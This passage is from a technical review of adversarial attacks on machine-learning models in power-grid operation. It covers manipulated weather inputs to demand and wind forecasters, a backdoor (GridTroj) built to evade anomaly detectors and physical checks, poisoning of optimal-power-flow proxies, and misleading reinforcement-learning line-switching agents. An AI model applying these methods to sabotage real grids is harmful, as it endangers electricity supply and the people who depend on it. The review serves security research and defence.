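Even without the attack, the forecast in this example was 45 MW too low, which is more than the 3 per cent reserve covers. The company would have been safe only because the program rounds up to whole units. The attacker removed that margin by lowering the forecast another 5 MW. If the original forecast had been exactly right, at 1,020 MW, the attacker would have had to lower it by about 50 MW, which takes a temperature error of ten degrees in this model.

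In the same example, every forecast from 971 to 1,456 MW requires three units, so an attack that lowers the forecast from 1,400 to 1,300 MW doesn't change which units run. An attacker who doesn't know the thresholds can only push the forecast as far as possible and hope to cross one.

### The Swiss simulation

Chen, Tan and Zhang did exactly that. They took hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities such as Zurich and Basel, trained three neural networks on 80 per cent of the data and used the rest for validation and testing. One was a feed-forward network, which takes all its inputs at once. The second was a recurrent network, which takes them hour by hour, and the third a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent type that can retain information for longer. The attacker could change each temperature by at most 4°F, or 2.2 °C. The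 average percentage errors were:

| Network | Correct temperatures | Attack via substitute model | Attack via queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Querying the real model worked better than designing the attack on a substitute model for all three networks, because queries measure how the real model's forecast changes with its inputs. Even when the attacker could change temperatures by no more than 1°F, the recurrent network's forecast moved by more than 500 MW in some hours, compared with a national demand of roughly 6,500 to 9,500 MW.

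The false forecasts then went into a unit commitment program with seven generators, 11,900 MW of capacity and a 3 per cent reserve. A second program tried to meet the real demand with whichever generators the first had switched on. Over 70 days of lowered forecasts, it had to disconnect customers (load shedding) on 19 days (27 per cent) with the substitute model and 22 days (31 per cent) with queries. In one case the false forecast left a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

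Demand also rose faster than the running generators could increase their output, which is a ramp violation, on 90 per cent of days with the substitute and 86 per cent with queries. One false forecast, for example, had flattened a steep early-morning rise in demand. Chen, Tan and Zhang do not give the equivalent rates for correct forecasts, so it is unclear how many of the ramp violations the attack caused.

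They also tested raised forecasts over three weeks. Small temperature changes added little cost beyond that of starting extra generators. With larger changes, the extra cost on some days reached around a fifth of a normal day's cost, or four to five times the normal cost of an hour's operation, about $72,000.

### Why a low forecast is usually worse than a high one

If the forecast is too high, the company runs a generator it didn't need, but a forecast that is too low can leave it short of a generator with too little time to start one. In the example with three units, suppose starting the third unit and running it for the evening costs €15,000. If demand stays low, the company has wasted that money. If the company leaves the unit off and has to disconnect 20 MW of customers for two hours, they go without 40 MWh. At an assumed €10,000 of harm per megawatt-hour, the loss is €400,000.

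The problem is worse after a blackout, when the grid company reconnects customers in stages and has little spare power. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines attacks that, during this period, alter a few weather inputs to a demand forecaster. If customers draw more power than forecast, the restoration plan can fail.

A forecast that is too high can also cause technical trouble. If each of the three units must produce at least 200 MW and demand falls to 550 MW at night, running all three produces at least 50 MW too much. Two units could have reduced their combined output to 400 MW. With three running, the operator has to switch one off or find another use for the extra power.

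Raised costs may also be harder to recognise as an attack. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) simulated a white-box attack on a demand forecaster for Texas that altered past demand and temperature data by up to 5 per cent. The attack raised generation costs by about 17 per cent over three months. The largest increases were mostly between 11:00 and 19:00, when demand is high and the last generators to start are expensive, while some early-morning hours became cheaper. The simulation ignored line limits and assumed perfect forecasts of wind and solar output, so the percentage is only a rough guide to real costs. Forecasts are often somewhat wrong anyway, as Li and colleagues point out, and a company could mistake such losses for ordinary forecast error.

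### What the Swiss simulation leaves out

The simulated grid company plans generation a day ahead and never revises the plan. A real company updates its forecasts, and when demand exceeds the forecast, the operator can start fast units such as hydropower plants or gas turbines, or import electricity. Switzerland has many hydropower plants and strong connections to its neighbours' grids. The load-shedding rates of 27 and 31 per cent are therefore better read as the share of days on which the company would have had to find extra power at short notice. Forecast updates would help less if they used the same false weather feed, although measured demand would gradually diverge from the forecast. The simulation also has no second forecast that might have exposed the error in the first.

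The small number of generators in this model probably reduces the number of shortages. The program rounds up to whole units, so large units usually leave spare capacity beyond the reserve. With many small units, capacity would follow the false forecast closely, and a peak forecast 10 per cent too low would cause a shortage almost every time. This helps explain why such large forecast errors led to load shedding on fewer than a third of the days.

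The simulation also has no network, only one total demand for the whole country. Line limits give an attacker more options, as in the example of the city from the first section. Generator A can securely send the city 80 MW, and generator B, inside the city, needs four hours to start. Suppose the city will need 85 MW and a town next to A will need 15 MW. With a correct forecast, the company switches on B to cover the city's last 5 MW. If an attacker moves 10 MW of the forecast from the city to the town, A appears able to supply everything and B stays off. The total forecast is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

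A follow-up by Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, adds these limits. An attacker who knows the network chooses local forecasts to falsify one by one, based on the damage each would do. In simulation, this caused load shedding with high probability on a 14-node test grid, and a limited number of local attacks had effects across a 118-node grid. Leaving out the network therefore probably understated the danger from a well-informed attacker.

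The attack's remaining weakness is how much the attacker must know. Chen, Tan and Zhang trained the substitute on the same data as the real model, and they acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could make the attack less effective. The query method avoids this problem and did slightly more damage, but the attacker must be able to query the forecaster. That is conceivable with a commercial forecasting service that answers customers' queries, but a grid company that runs its own model internally would not normally accept queries from outsiders. Both methods also assume that the attacker knows which type of neural network the company uses.

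### Wind and solar forecasts

Conventional generators supply whatever demand remains after wind and solar output. Forecasting 500 MW too much wind therefore has the same effect on the schedule as forecasting 500 MW too little demand, so the more harmful error for wind is a forecast that is too high, rather than too low as with demand.

Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, attacked two types of wind forecaster in a white-box setting, changing wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The typical error of the first, an LSTM network that predicts the output of a single wind farm, rose only from 12.9 to 15.3 per cent of installed capacity. The second was a convolutional network, a design from image recognition, which predicts output for the whole of Germany from weather maps. It was more accurate in normal use, but under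 attack its error rose from 5.2 to 46.2 per cent. For a fleet of 50,000 MW, that is an increase from about 2,600 MW to about 23,000 MW.

Physics cannot account for an error of that size. From the power curve of a common turbine, Heinrich and colleagues calculated that a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never shift the turbine's output by more than 10 per cent of its rated power. They suspect that the number of inputs is responsible. The national model uses five maps of 8,500 cells for every hour it predicts, or 42,500 wind speeds, while the model for a single farm uses eight for its whole eight-hour forecast. By the square-root rule from the first section, coordinated errors would be about 200 times as large as random ones with 42,500 inputs, and about three times as large with eight. Real models aren't simple weighted sums, but the explanation fits a test in which random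 noise within the same limit left the national model's error almost unchanged, at 5.2 per cent.

Heinrich and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the false forecast in advance. This matters because an attack that only maximises the error may produce a forecast so odd that the operator rejects it. They could steer the national model close to all four shapes they chose, which were rising, falling, constant and zigzag. In one example, the model for a single farm followed the attacker's target closely only when the limit was 20 times larger. At that limit, the false wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast, as they would if the wind had really changed.

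Simple physical checks can catch some of these attacks. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) examines a model that forecasts electricity prices, which some consumers use to decide when to draw power. The attacks changed the day-ahead solar and onshore wind forecasts more than any other input. Attacks without a set target tended to push solar output below zero, which is impossible. Resetting those values to zero sometimes removed much of the false change.

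### Newer forecasting models

The networks in the Swiss study are now old designs. Many recent forecasters are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Some are foundation models, which developers train on large collections of data from many fields so that a user can apply them to a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six of these models, with very different results. On electricity data, a white-box attack added 27 times the original error for TimesFM, but only 18 per cent for UniTS. On solar data, it added 49 times and 34 per cent. A black-box attack was much weaker against TimesFM, adding about one and a half times the original error on electricity data, and had almost no effect on UniTS.

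These figures are hard to compare with the Swiss ones. The models forecast a series from its own past values, so the attacker falsified past electricity readings, including all of them in the harshest setting. In a dispatch centre, those readings would normally come through SCADA, which is harder to reach than an outside weather service. The limits on how far the attacker could change the readings also depended on how much each series varies, so they don't correspond to a fixed number of degrees.

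Giving a model a longer history improved its normal accuracy but also gave the attacker more values to change. When the attacker could falsify half the values, extending the history from 128 to 512 values raised the error more than sevenfold. Changes to the most recent values affected the forecast most. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to white-box attacks, though TimesFM was an exception. TimeMoE resisted the white-box attack on solar data fairly well, but the black-box attack more than doubled its error. Its design probably makes it hard to use the gradients that the white-box attack relies on, without making the model robust to other attacks. A company that tests a forecaster with only one type of attack could therefore easily overestimate its safety.

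### Attacks aimed at cost

All these attacks aim to change the forecast, but changing the forecast does not always make operation more expensive. An attacker can also aim directly at raising costs. The 2023 review by Zhang and colleagues describes an early method of this kind, which targeted a forecast of inertia, the energy stored in rotating generators that slows changes in frequency. The attack made operation as expensive as possible while keeping the forecast error as small as possible.

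*Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to transformer-based forecasters with a method called GridTroj, which plants a backdoor triggered by a pattern in the recent input data. GridTroj first looks for the hours in which a wrong forecast would cost the most. It then searches past data for real patterns of output that would be expensive if the company planned for them on the wrong day, and adjusts them to do more harm. Finally, it trains the forecaster to produce an adjusted pattern whenever it receives the trigger.

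The tests used simulated local distribution networks with 13 to 123 nodes and forecasts for resources such as solar panels. In economic dispatch, GridTroj raised the average cost to 18.5 per cent above the lowest possible, compared with 1.3 per cent for a clean forecaster. Two earlier backdoor methods, designed only to produce a preset false forecast, reached 13.3 and 15.0 per cent. In one comparison, GridTroj did more damage than an earlier method even though its forecasts deviated less.

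In one case study, the false forecast predicted too much solar power, so the battery didn't charge enough in advance. In the evening, the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt electric car charging. When the simulated grid company could not limit car charging, the optimisation program found no workable schedule.

The backdoor was also hard to detect. GridTroj's error on clean inputs was close to that of a normal model, and two anomaly detectors did little better than guessing. Physical checks caught some of the earlier methods' forecasts, which included solar power at night, but found almost nothing wrong with GridTroj's.

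The attack requires more access than the paper's term "black-box" suggests. The paper uses the term because the attacker doesn't know the company's model, but the attacker can observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the scheduling program, and must later insert the trigger into live data. The training procedure also updates the forecaster and the trigger generator in turn. These conditions fit a supplier who delivers a compromised model better than an outsider who slips false records into a company's archive.

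## Can models that compute the dispatch be misled?

In the Swiss simulation, the false forecast went into a conventional program, which chose a sensible schedule for the wrong demand. When a neural network computes the dispatch instead, the schedule can be wrong even if every input is right. An attacker can search for conditions that cause such errors, or corrupt the training data to make them more frequent. Researchers have tried both on small test grids.

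### How an OPF proxy learns

An OPF proxy learns to imitate a conventional solver, usually on random variations around a typical demand pattern. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give a typical training objective. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \|\hat{y}_i - y_i\|^2 + \lambda \, \|\max(0, \hat{y}_i - \bar{y})\|^2 + \lambda \, \|\max(0, \underline{y} - \hat{y}_i)\|^2 \Big)$$

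Here $y_i$ is the solver's dispatch for demand pattern $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the proxy's prediction, and $\underline{y}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the lower and upper limits. The first term measures accuracy. The other two, weighted by $\lambda$, penalise predictions that fall outside the limits. Some proxies train on the first term alone, which *LUMINA* (2026) notes does not explicitly enforce the limits.

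Proxies also differ in what they predict. One design predicts only the generator settings, and a conventional power-flow calculation then works out the voltages and line flows from them. Another design predicts the voltage at every node and uses simple formulas to obtain the flows. On test grids with 57 to 793 nodes, Giraud and colleagues found the generator-setting design 40 to 140 times faster than a conventional solver, and the voltage design roughly 7,000 to 60,000 times faster. The voltage design is faster because it skips the calculation that guarantees generation and demand balance, so its errors can leave individual nodes with slightly too much or too little power.

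### Why a small error can breach a limit

The cheapest dispatch is usually exactly at a limit, because the solver takes power from the cheapest generator until it reaches one. In the earlier example of the city that needs 120 MW, the secure dispatch takes 80 MW from generator A because one circuit could carry no more than that if the other failed. A proxy that predicts 81 MW is off by just over 1 per cent, but its dispatch is not secure. A prediction of 79 MW would have been secure and only slightly more expensive.

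If the proxy's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, it breaches a limit like this one half the time. With ten such limits and independent errors, it would stay within all ten once in 1,024 cases. Most of the breaches would be very small, so their size matters more than their number.

Penalties in training make breaches smaller but don't eliminate them. Suppose a proxy can't tell two similar situations apart and predicts the same output $q$ for generator A in both. In one, the best output is 80 MW and anything higher breaches the circuit limit. In the other, a town next to A uses 4 MW, so the best output is 84 MW and this is safe. For any $q$ from 80 to 84, training minimises

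$$(q - 80)^2 + (q - 84)^2 + \lambda (q - 80)^2$$

and the minimum is at

$$q = 80 + \frac{4}{2 + \lambda}$$

Without a penalty, the proxy predicts 82 MW and breaches the limit by 2 MW when the town uses nothing. The breach falls to 1 MW with $\lambda = 2$ and to 0.1 MW with $\lambda = 38$, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. The penalty also raises the cost of supply when the town uses 4 MW. With $\lambda = 38$, A then produces 80.1 MW instead of 84, and generator B supplies the rest at €30 more per megawatt-hour.

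*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulation, where a heavier penalty reduced violations but could not rule them out. In *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021) instead train the proxy on limits slightly tighter than the real ones. If the proxy in the example learned a limit of 78 MW, an error of 1 MW would not breach the real limit, but the grid company would pay an extra €60 an hour even when the prediction was exact.

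A low average error in cost doesn't show that a proxy respects the grid's limits. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen or so methods on the same test grids. On the 300-node grid with the simplified DC model, plain linear regression produced dispatches whose average cost was within 0.003 per cent of the optimum, but they violated network limits. Too much output from one generator and too little from another can almost cancel out in the total cost while changing how much power each line carries.

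### Infeasible, costly or wrongly declared safe

The secure dispatch for the city costs €3,600 an hour. If the proxy instead schedules 85 MW from A and 35 MW from B, the schedule is infeasible, because the loss of one circuit would overload the other by 5 MW. It costs €3,450, less than the true optimum, so an unusually cheap schedule can be a warning sign. A conventional power-flow calculation that includes the loss of each line would show the overload before the schedule reached the generators.

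If the proxy schedules 70 MW from A and 50 MW from B, every limit holds, but the city pays €3,900 an hour. A safety check would pass this schedule, and only a comparison with a conventional solver would reveal the extra €300. This kind of error might suit an attacker who profits from generator B.

A neural network that replaces the safety check can wrongly show the grid as safe. Suppose A is producing 85 MW and the model predicts that, if one circuit were lost, the other would carry 78 MW. It would actually carry 85 MW, but the operator sees a flow below the limit and has no reason to act. This error is more dangerous than the other two because it also removes the warning that would have exposed an infeasible schedule.

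### Searching for false reports of safety

Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched systematically for errors of this kind in CANOS-PF, a graph neural network that predicts the results of an AC power-flow calculation. A graph neural network passes information between nodes along the lines that connect them. Parker trained CANOS-PF on 48,600 solved cases for a 14-node test grid.

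The first search looks for the largest possible error:

$$\max_x \; \big( y_{\text{NN},i} - y_{\text{PF},i} \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_{\text{NN}} = \text{NN}(x), \quad y_{\text{PF}} = \text{PF}(x), \quad L \le x \le U$$

The list $x$ describes the state of the grid, including the power and voltage at each generator. NN is the neural network, PF is the conventional AC calculation, and $i$ is the output under attack, such as the voltage at one node. $L$ and $U$ keep every input within its permitted range. Parker searched in both directions for every node, and 23 of the resulting 28 problems converged. The largest error in voltage was 0.08 per unit, or 8 per cent of the nominal voltage. The largest error in reactive power, the part of AC power that supports voltage, was 3.7 per unit, which would be 370 megavars on the customary base of 100.

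The second search looks for the smallest change that produces a false report of safety:

$$\min_x \; \|x - x_0\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_{\text{NN},i} \ge 0.94, \quad y_{\text{PF},i} \le 0.90, \quad L \le x \le U$$

Here $x_0$ is a case from the training data, and the lowest permitted voltage is 0.94 per unit. The search must find a state in which the neural network predicts a permitted voltage but the AC equations give 0.90 or less. It minimises the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, which tends to favour changing a few inputs over changing many.

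Parker ran this search for nine nodes and ten starting cases. Of the 90 problems, 64 converged, and most of those solutions changed two or fewer inputs. The easiest changed a single generator voltage by 0.04 per unit, and one of the harder ones changed six inputs. The network's average squared error on the points from both searches was 0.7, more than 2,000 times its error on the training data.

The solver searches only locally, so its failure to converge on the 26 problems doesn't prove that the network is safe in those cases. It may also have missed even smaller changes than the ones it found. Parker held demand fixed and expects that letting it vary would produce worse errors.

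However, these results don't mean that measurement noise would cause such errors. A 4 per cent change in voltage is well above ordinary noise, and the search had full access to the model. The neural network and the AC equations also receive the same input $x$, so $x$ represents a real state of the grid rather than a false reading. To exploit the error, an attacker would have to bring the grid into that state or wait for it to occur. The operator could also run into the error without an attacker, for example by using the network to predict what would happen at a lower generator voltage.

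Many of the solutions set generator voltages close to the lower limit of 0.94. Parker concludes that more training examples near that limit could make the network more robust. This suggests a gap in the training data, which ordinary tests would miss if the test cases had the same gap. Giraud and colleagues note that random testing can also miss the rare inputs with the worst violations, so they compute proven bounds instead.

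Searches for the smallest change took an average of 14 seconds each when they converged, so a grid company could use the same method to test a neural network before buying it. It is less clear whether the method would work on a grid with thousands of nodes, because Parker tested only the small grid. The computing time depends mainly on evaluating the neural network and its slopes at every step.

### Poisoned training data

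Researchers have paid more attention to evasion than to poisoning. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed both kinds of attack on power systems and attributed the difference to a common assumption that training data are secure. They found poisoning studies on demand forecasts, electricity-theft detectors and grid-event classifiers, but their two examples for grid operation were a program that sets electricity prices and a model that predicts a power station's output. Fewer of the poisoning studies than of the evasion studies proposed a defence. The review contains no new experiment, so it shows a gap in the research but not how likely poisoning is in practice.

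An earlier paper, *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022), tested an attack on a neural network that locates faults in a simulated 68-node grid. A small number of poisoned examples planted a backdoor in the network. The network remained accurate on clean data but located faults incorrectly when the input contained the trigger. An operator who sent a repair crew to the wrong line would lose time, though the dispatch itself might still be sound.

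In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) extended this research to OPF proxies. They poisoned three proxies for DC-OPF on a 200-node test grid, each of which enforces the limits differently. One used training penalties like those described above. Another, DC3, predicts part of the dispatch, calculates the rest from the equations that must hold exactly, and then takes correction steps towards the permitted region.

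The last, LOOP-LC, converts the neural network's output into a dispatch that always satisfies the limits. In a simplified version with one generator that can produce between 0 and 80 MW, the network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a formula turns −1 into 0 MW, 0.5 into 60 MW and 1 into 80 MW. Poisoning can make the network output a bad number, but every number it can output corresponds to a permitted level of generation.

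The attack altered the demand figures in the training data in whichever direction increased the proxy's error, by up to 75 per cent of each original value. It aimed to make the proxies schedule more generation than necessary. In the results, the gap from the optimum is the average difference from the true optimal value, and the distance from feasibility is how far the average dispatch lay from the nearest one that satisfied every limit:

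| Method | Gap from optimum, clean data | Gap from optimum, poisoned data | Distance from feasibility, clean data | Distance from feasibility, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11.4% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |

Agah, Li and Mohammadi give no unit for the distance, so it can only be used to compare the methods. On clean data DC3 came closest to the optimum, but after poisoning it did worst on both measures. A grid company that chose a proxy by its accuracy on clean data would therefore have picked the one that poisoning degraded most. More correction steps might have brought DC3 closer to the permitted region, but they would have taken more time and could have moved the dispatch further from the optimum.

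LOOP-LC always satisfied the limits, as its design guarantees, but its gap from the optimum almost tripled. The guarantee covers only the limits supplied to the formula, so if someone raised a line's recorded limit, LOOP-LC would apply the false limit, as a conventional solver would.

The size of these effects is weak evidence about a realistic attack, because the experiment used only 200 samples and the attacker knew the dataset and roughly how the neural networks were built. Agah, Li and Mohammadi argue that changes of 75 per cent would be hard to notice because most of the original values were small. But a grid company that checks its training data seems likely to notice them. When a record pairs a demand pattern with a solver's dispatch, the company can run the solver again and compare the answers. If 5 per cent of 10,000 records were false, checking 100 at random in this way would have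 a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one.

A subtler attacker could delete the records for winter evenings, when the grid is under the most strain, and leave the rest correct. Rerunning the solver on the remaining records would reveal no errors, but the proxy would have no examples of heavy demand. Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, found that a proxy's performance depends heavily on the quality of its training data. Their method looks for examples in which different combinations of limits determine the solution, and the same idea could help a grid company find combinations missing from its archive.

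### How much of the fragility comes from the grid itself?

A conventional solver can fail too, when no dispatch satisfies all the limits. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, looked for the smallest change in demand that causes this failure. Their study involves no neural network. Running generators can change their output freely within their limits, whatever the cost, so the failure occurs only when no adjustment to their output would satisfy all the limits.

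Suppose generator B in the city can produce at most 50 MW. A can securely send another 80 MW, so together they can meet up to 130 MW of demand. If the city uses 120 MW and is divided into 40 neighbourhoods, raising demand by slightly more than 0.25 MW in each makes a secure dispatch impossible. An increase of 10 MW in one neighbourhood would be easier to notice. Chevalier and Wheeler measure the size of a change by the sum of its squares, which is about 2.5 for the scattered change and 100 for the concentrated one. By this measure, the smallest harmful change usually involves many nodes.

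To search for such a change, they first need a mathematical test for whether a dispatch exists. The limits have the form

$$Ap + B\delta + c \le 0$$

where $p$ is the list of generator outputs, $\delta$ is the list of demand changes, and $A$, $B$ and $c$ describe the grid. A result called Farkas' lemma states that no $p$ satisfies all these limits exactly when there is a list of weights $\mu \ge 0$ such that

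$$A^T \mu = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mu^T (B\delta + c) > 0$$

The weights combine the limits so that the generator outputs cancel out, leaving a contradiction. In the city, adding the limits $p_A \le 80$ and $p_B \le 50$ gives a total output of at most 130 MW, but a demand of 131 MW would require a total of 131 MW.

The search has to choose $\delta$ and $\mu$ together, which makes it hard to prove that a solution is the smallest. On a 14-node grid, a commercial solver found the smallest change but could not prove it after an hour. Chevalier and Wheeler therefore also looked for a rule that adjusts the generators in proportion to the changes in demand and keeps every limit satisfied for all changes up to a certain size. No harmful change can be smaller than that size, so if the smallest harmful change found so far matches it, that change must be the smallest possible.

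On six of the seven test grids, the smallest harmful change found was within 1 per cent of the largest change the rule guaranteed to be safe. On the seventh, which had 118 nodes, the smallest harmful change found had a sum of squares of 0.580, while the rule guaranteed safety only up to 0.409.

Some of these changes are very small. On the 57-node grid, the squared changes summed to 0.0547, whose square root corresponds to about 23 MW on the customary base of 100 MW per unit. If demand changed equally at all 42 nodes that have any, each change would be 3.6 MW, on a grid that Giraud and colleagues list with 1,250 MW of demand. In the actual solution, demand rose slightly at some nodes and fell slightly at others. But on a 60-node grid, the figure corresponding to the 23 MW was almost 300 MW, so how easily a conventional dispatch becomes impossible depends strongly on the grid. The tests also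 left out reserves and the N−1 rule, which would leave less room for changes in demand.

When no dispatch is possible, a conventional solver reports that it found no solution. If false readings caused the problem, this is a false alarm, and the operator might disconnect customers unnecessarily, but at least the operator knows that something is wrong. By contrast, an OPF proxy normally returns a dispatch for any input, including one for which no secure dispatch exists.

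A grid company can separate the two causes by giving a conventional solver the same input as the proxy. If the solver finds a feasible dispatch and the proxy does not, the failure comes from learning. Liu, He and colleagues made this comparison possible by keeping only demand patterns for which a conventional solver had found a feasible solution. They trained their models on typical conditions for a 118-node grid and tested them with heavy demand and congested lines. With the full AC model, the prediction error of the neural network that had ranked highest rose from 0.306 to 87.063 per cent. Penalties during training did not prevent the failure, and on the simplified DC model the penalised networks had violations of the same magnitude as a plain one.

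That test combined heavy demand with new operating limits, which the trained networks did not receive, so part of the error comes from outdated information. In another test, Liu, He and colleagues kept the original limits and roughly doubled the random variation in demand. Errors, violations and cost gaps typically grew only two to three times. A grid near its limits has less room for any error, and these proxies also made much larger errors there.

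Only two methods kept violations low under heavy demand, and both follow the neural network with a conventional optimisation that uses the new limits. On the 300-node AC grid under typical conditions, adding a repair step raised a proxy's time per case from 0.018 to 1.55 seconds, and the repair still failed in 108 of 1,000 cases. All of the proxy's predictions in those tests failed the check that triggers the repair, so the conventional solver ran every time.

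## What happens when a learned controller is misled step after step?

An OPF proxy treats each problem separately, so a wrong answer for 12:00 does not affect its answer for 12:05. But each action by a controller trained with reinforcement learning changes the grid it faces at the next step, so the effects of false data can last after the readings are correct again. Most of the research relevant to dispatch concerns agents for topology control.

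### How an agent learns to switch lines

At every step the agent receives an observation listing the flow on each line, the demand and generation at each node, and how the lines currently connect. It then chooses an action, such as reconnecting a line or splitting a substation's busbars, or does nothing. The simulator returns a reward, which is typically higher when the lines have more spare capacity, with a large penalty for a blackout.

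An action that helps now can cause trouble later, so many agents learn the long-term value of each action:

$$Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \,\big|\, s, a \,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the grid, $a$ is the action, $r_k$ is the reward at the $k$-th step from now, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that earns 5 at once and nothing afterwards is worth 5, while one that earns 3 at each of the next three steps is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, so the agent chooses the second. A neural network estimates these values, or outputs a probability for each action directly.

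Most of the topology experiments run in Grid2Op, a simulator that the French transmission company RTE created for its "Learning to Run a Power Network" contests. Each step represents five minutes, and the agent mainly tries to keep the grid running for as many steps as possible. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2020 contest on robustness. Each observation contained 1,429 values, and the agent could choose among 66,918 substation configurations, switch lines and redispatch generators. A line that was overloaded for three consecutive steps disconnected and stayed out for at least ten steps.

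Lehna and colleagues also improved the agent that had come second in that contest. Their version, the curriculum agent, first learns to imitate a rule-based program that tests a shortlist of actions in simulation, and then improves by trial and error. It uses its neural network only when a line exceeds 90 per cent of its limit. The network ranks the actions, and the agent checks them in that order until it finds a suitable one. At other times the agent follows fixed rules, reconnecting lines and, when every line is below 80 per cent, returning substations to their original layout if this does better in simulation. The agent scored 49.1 on a scale that goes up to 100, and an improved rule-based program scored 48.9, so the main advantage of the neural network was speed.

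The contest had an opponent of its own, which disconnected lines more or less at random. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses a similar test on a 118-node grid, where the opponent can disconnect up to three lines per step. These outages are real and the agent can see them. An agent that handles them well may still fail when a false reading hides the true state of the grid.

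### Why errors add up, and why timing matters

An attack on observations changes what the controller receives but leaves the grid itself alone:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \; \pi(s_t + \delta_t), \; v_t\big)$$

The controller $\pi$ chooses its action from the false observation $s_t + \delta_t$. That action and outside conditions $v_t$, such as demand, then move the grid from its true state $s_t$ to the next state. If $\delta$ returns to zero at the next step, the controller observes the grid correctly, but its earlier mistake has already altered the grid's state.

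Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each with a limit of 100 MW, and false readings lead the agent to disconnect one of them. At night the city uses 150 MW, so the load on each remaining line rises from 50 to 75 MW, which is within the limit. In the evening the city uses 240 MW, so each line's load rises from 80 to 120 MW, which is over the limit. In the 2020 contest, an agent had to wait three steps before reconnecting a line it had disconnected, which is about as long as the other two lines can stay overloaded. Unless the agent finds another remedy, both lines disconnect and the city loses power, even if every reading after the first step is correct.

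In this example, an attack can succeed only when demand is above 200 MW. If demand is that high for one hour a day, an attack at a random time succeeds once in 24 attempts, but an attacker who can see the readings can wait for that hour. The attacker also has 288 steps a day in which to try. If false data lead to a harmful action in 1 per cent of steps, the chance of at least one such action in a day is 94 per cent.

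Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization*, tested topology agents on grids with 14 and 118 nodes. They constructed perturbations to make the agent perform as badly as possible and proposed several indices for recognising the dangerous ones. Performance fell especially far when one of these indices was abnormal. The 2023 review by Zhang and colleagues describes research on topology agents in which researchers rate each moment by how much damage an attack would do then.

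Besides falsifying the observations of such a controller, an attacker can target its environment, rewards, actions or learned policy (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, give a practical reason for concentrating on observations. They expect a grid company to keep the model and its reward function on secure computers, and to protect the systems that carry out switching commands to a high standard. But missing and erroneous readings can be common even without an attacker.

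### Random noise against chosen perturbations

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of such attacks. The test compared chosen perturbations with random noise, limiting both to 5 per cent of the normalised observation. The black-box attack estimated the slopes from queries, as in the attacks on demand forecasts, and aimed to push the agent's action as far as possible from the one it would have taken on correct data.

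In the voltage task, the agents controlled generators and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits. PPO and A2C are two standard training methods. The conventional controller optimises its actions using an approximate model of the grid. Rewards in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

| Task and controller | No attack | Random noise | Chosen perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
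| Voltage, 39 nodes, conventional (reward) | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Voltage, 39 nodes, PPO (reward) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Voltage, 39 nodes, A2C (reward) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Topology agent (reward) | 202 | 169 | 42 |
| Topology agent (steps survived) | 17.9 | 14.4 | 4.9 |

Without an attack, A2C and the conventional controller performed almost equally well. Under attack, A2C's penalty grew nearly sixfold, while the conventional controller's grew by less than three quarters. Random noise did much less harm than chosen perturbations, and PPO's average reward improved under it. That improvement is probably due to chance, because results varied widely between runs. Under chosen perturbations, PPO's reward had a standard deviation of 12.5, so the attack had little effect in some runs and was disastrous in others.

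Chen and colleagues also tried to steer the grid into a particular state. On a 6-node grid, false readings caused the PPO agent to charge a battery during peak demand. This overloaded the battery's supply line for more than 8 hours of a 24-hour test. Such an attack is closer to what a saboteur would want than changing as many of the agent's actions as possible.

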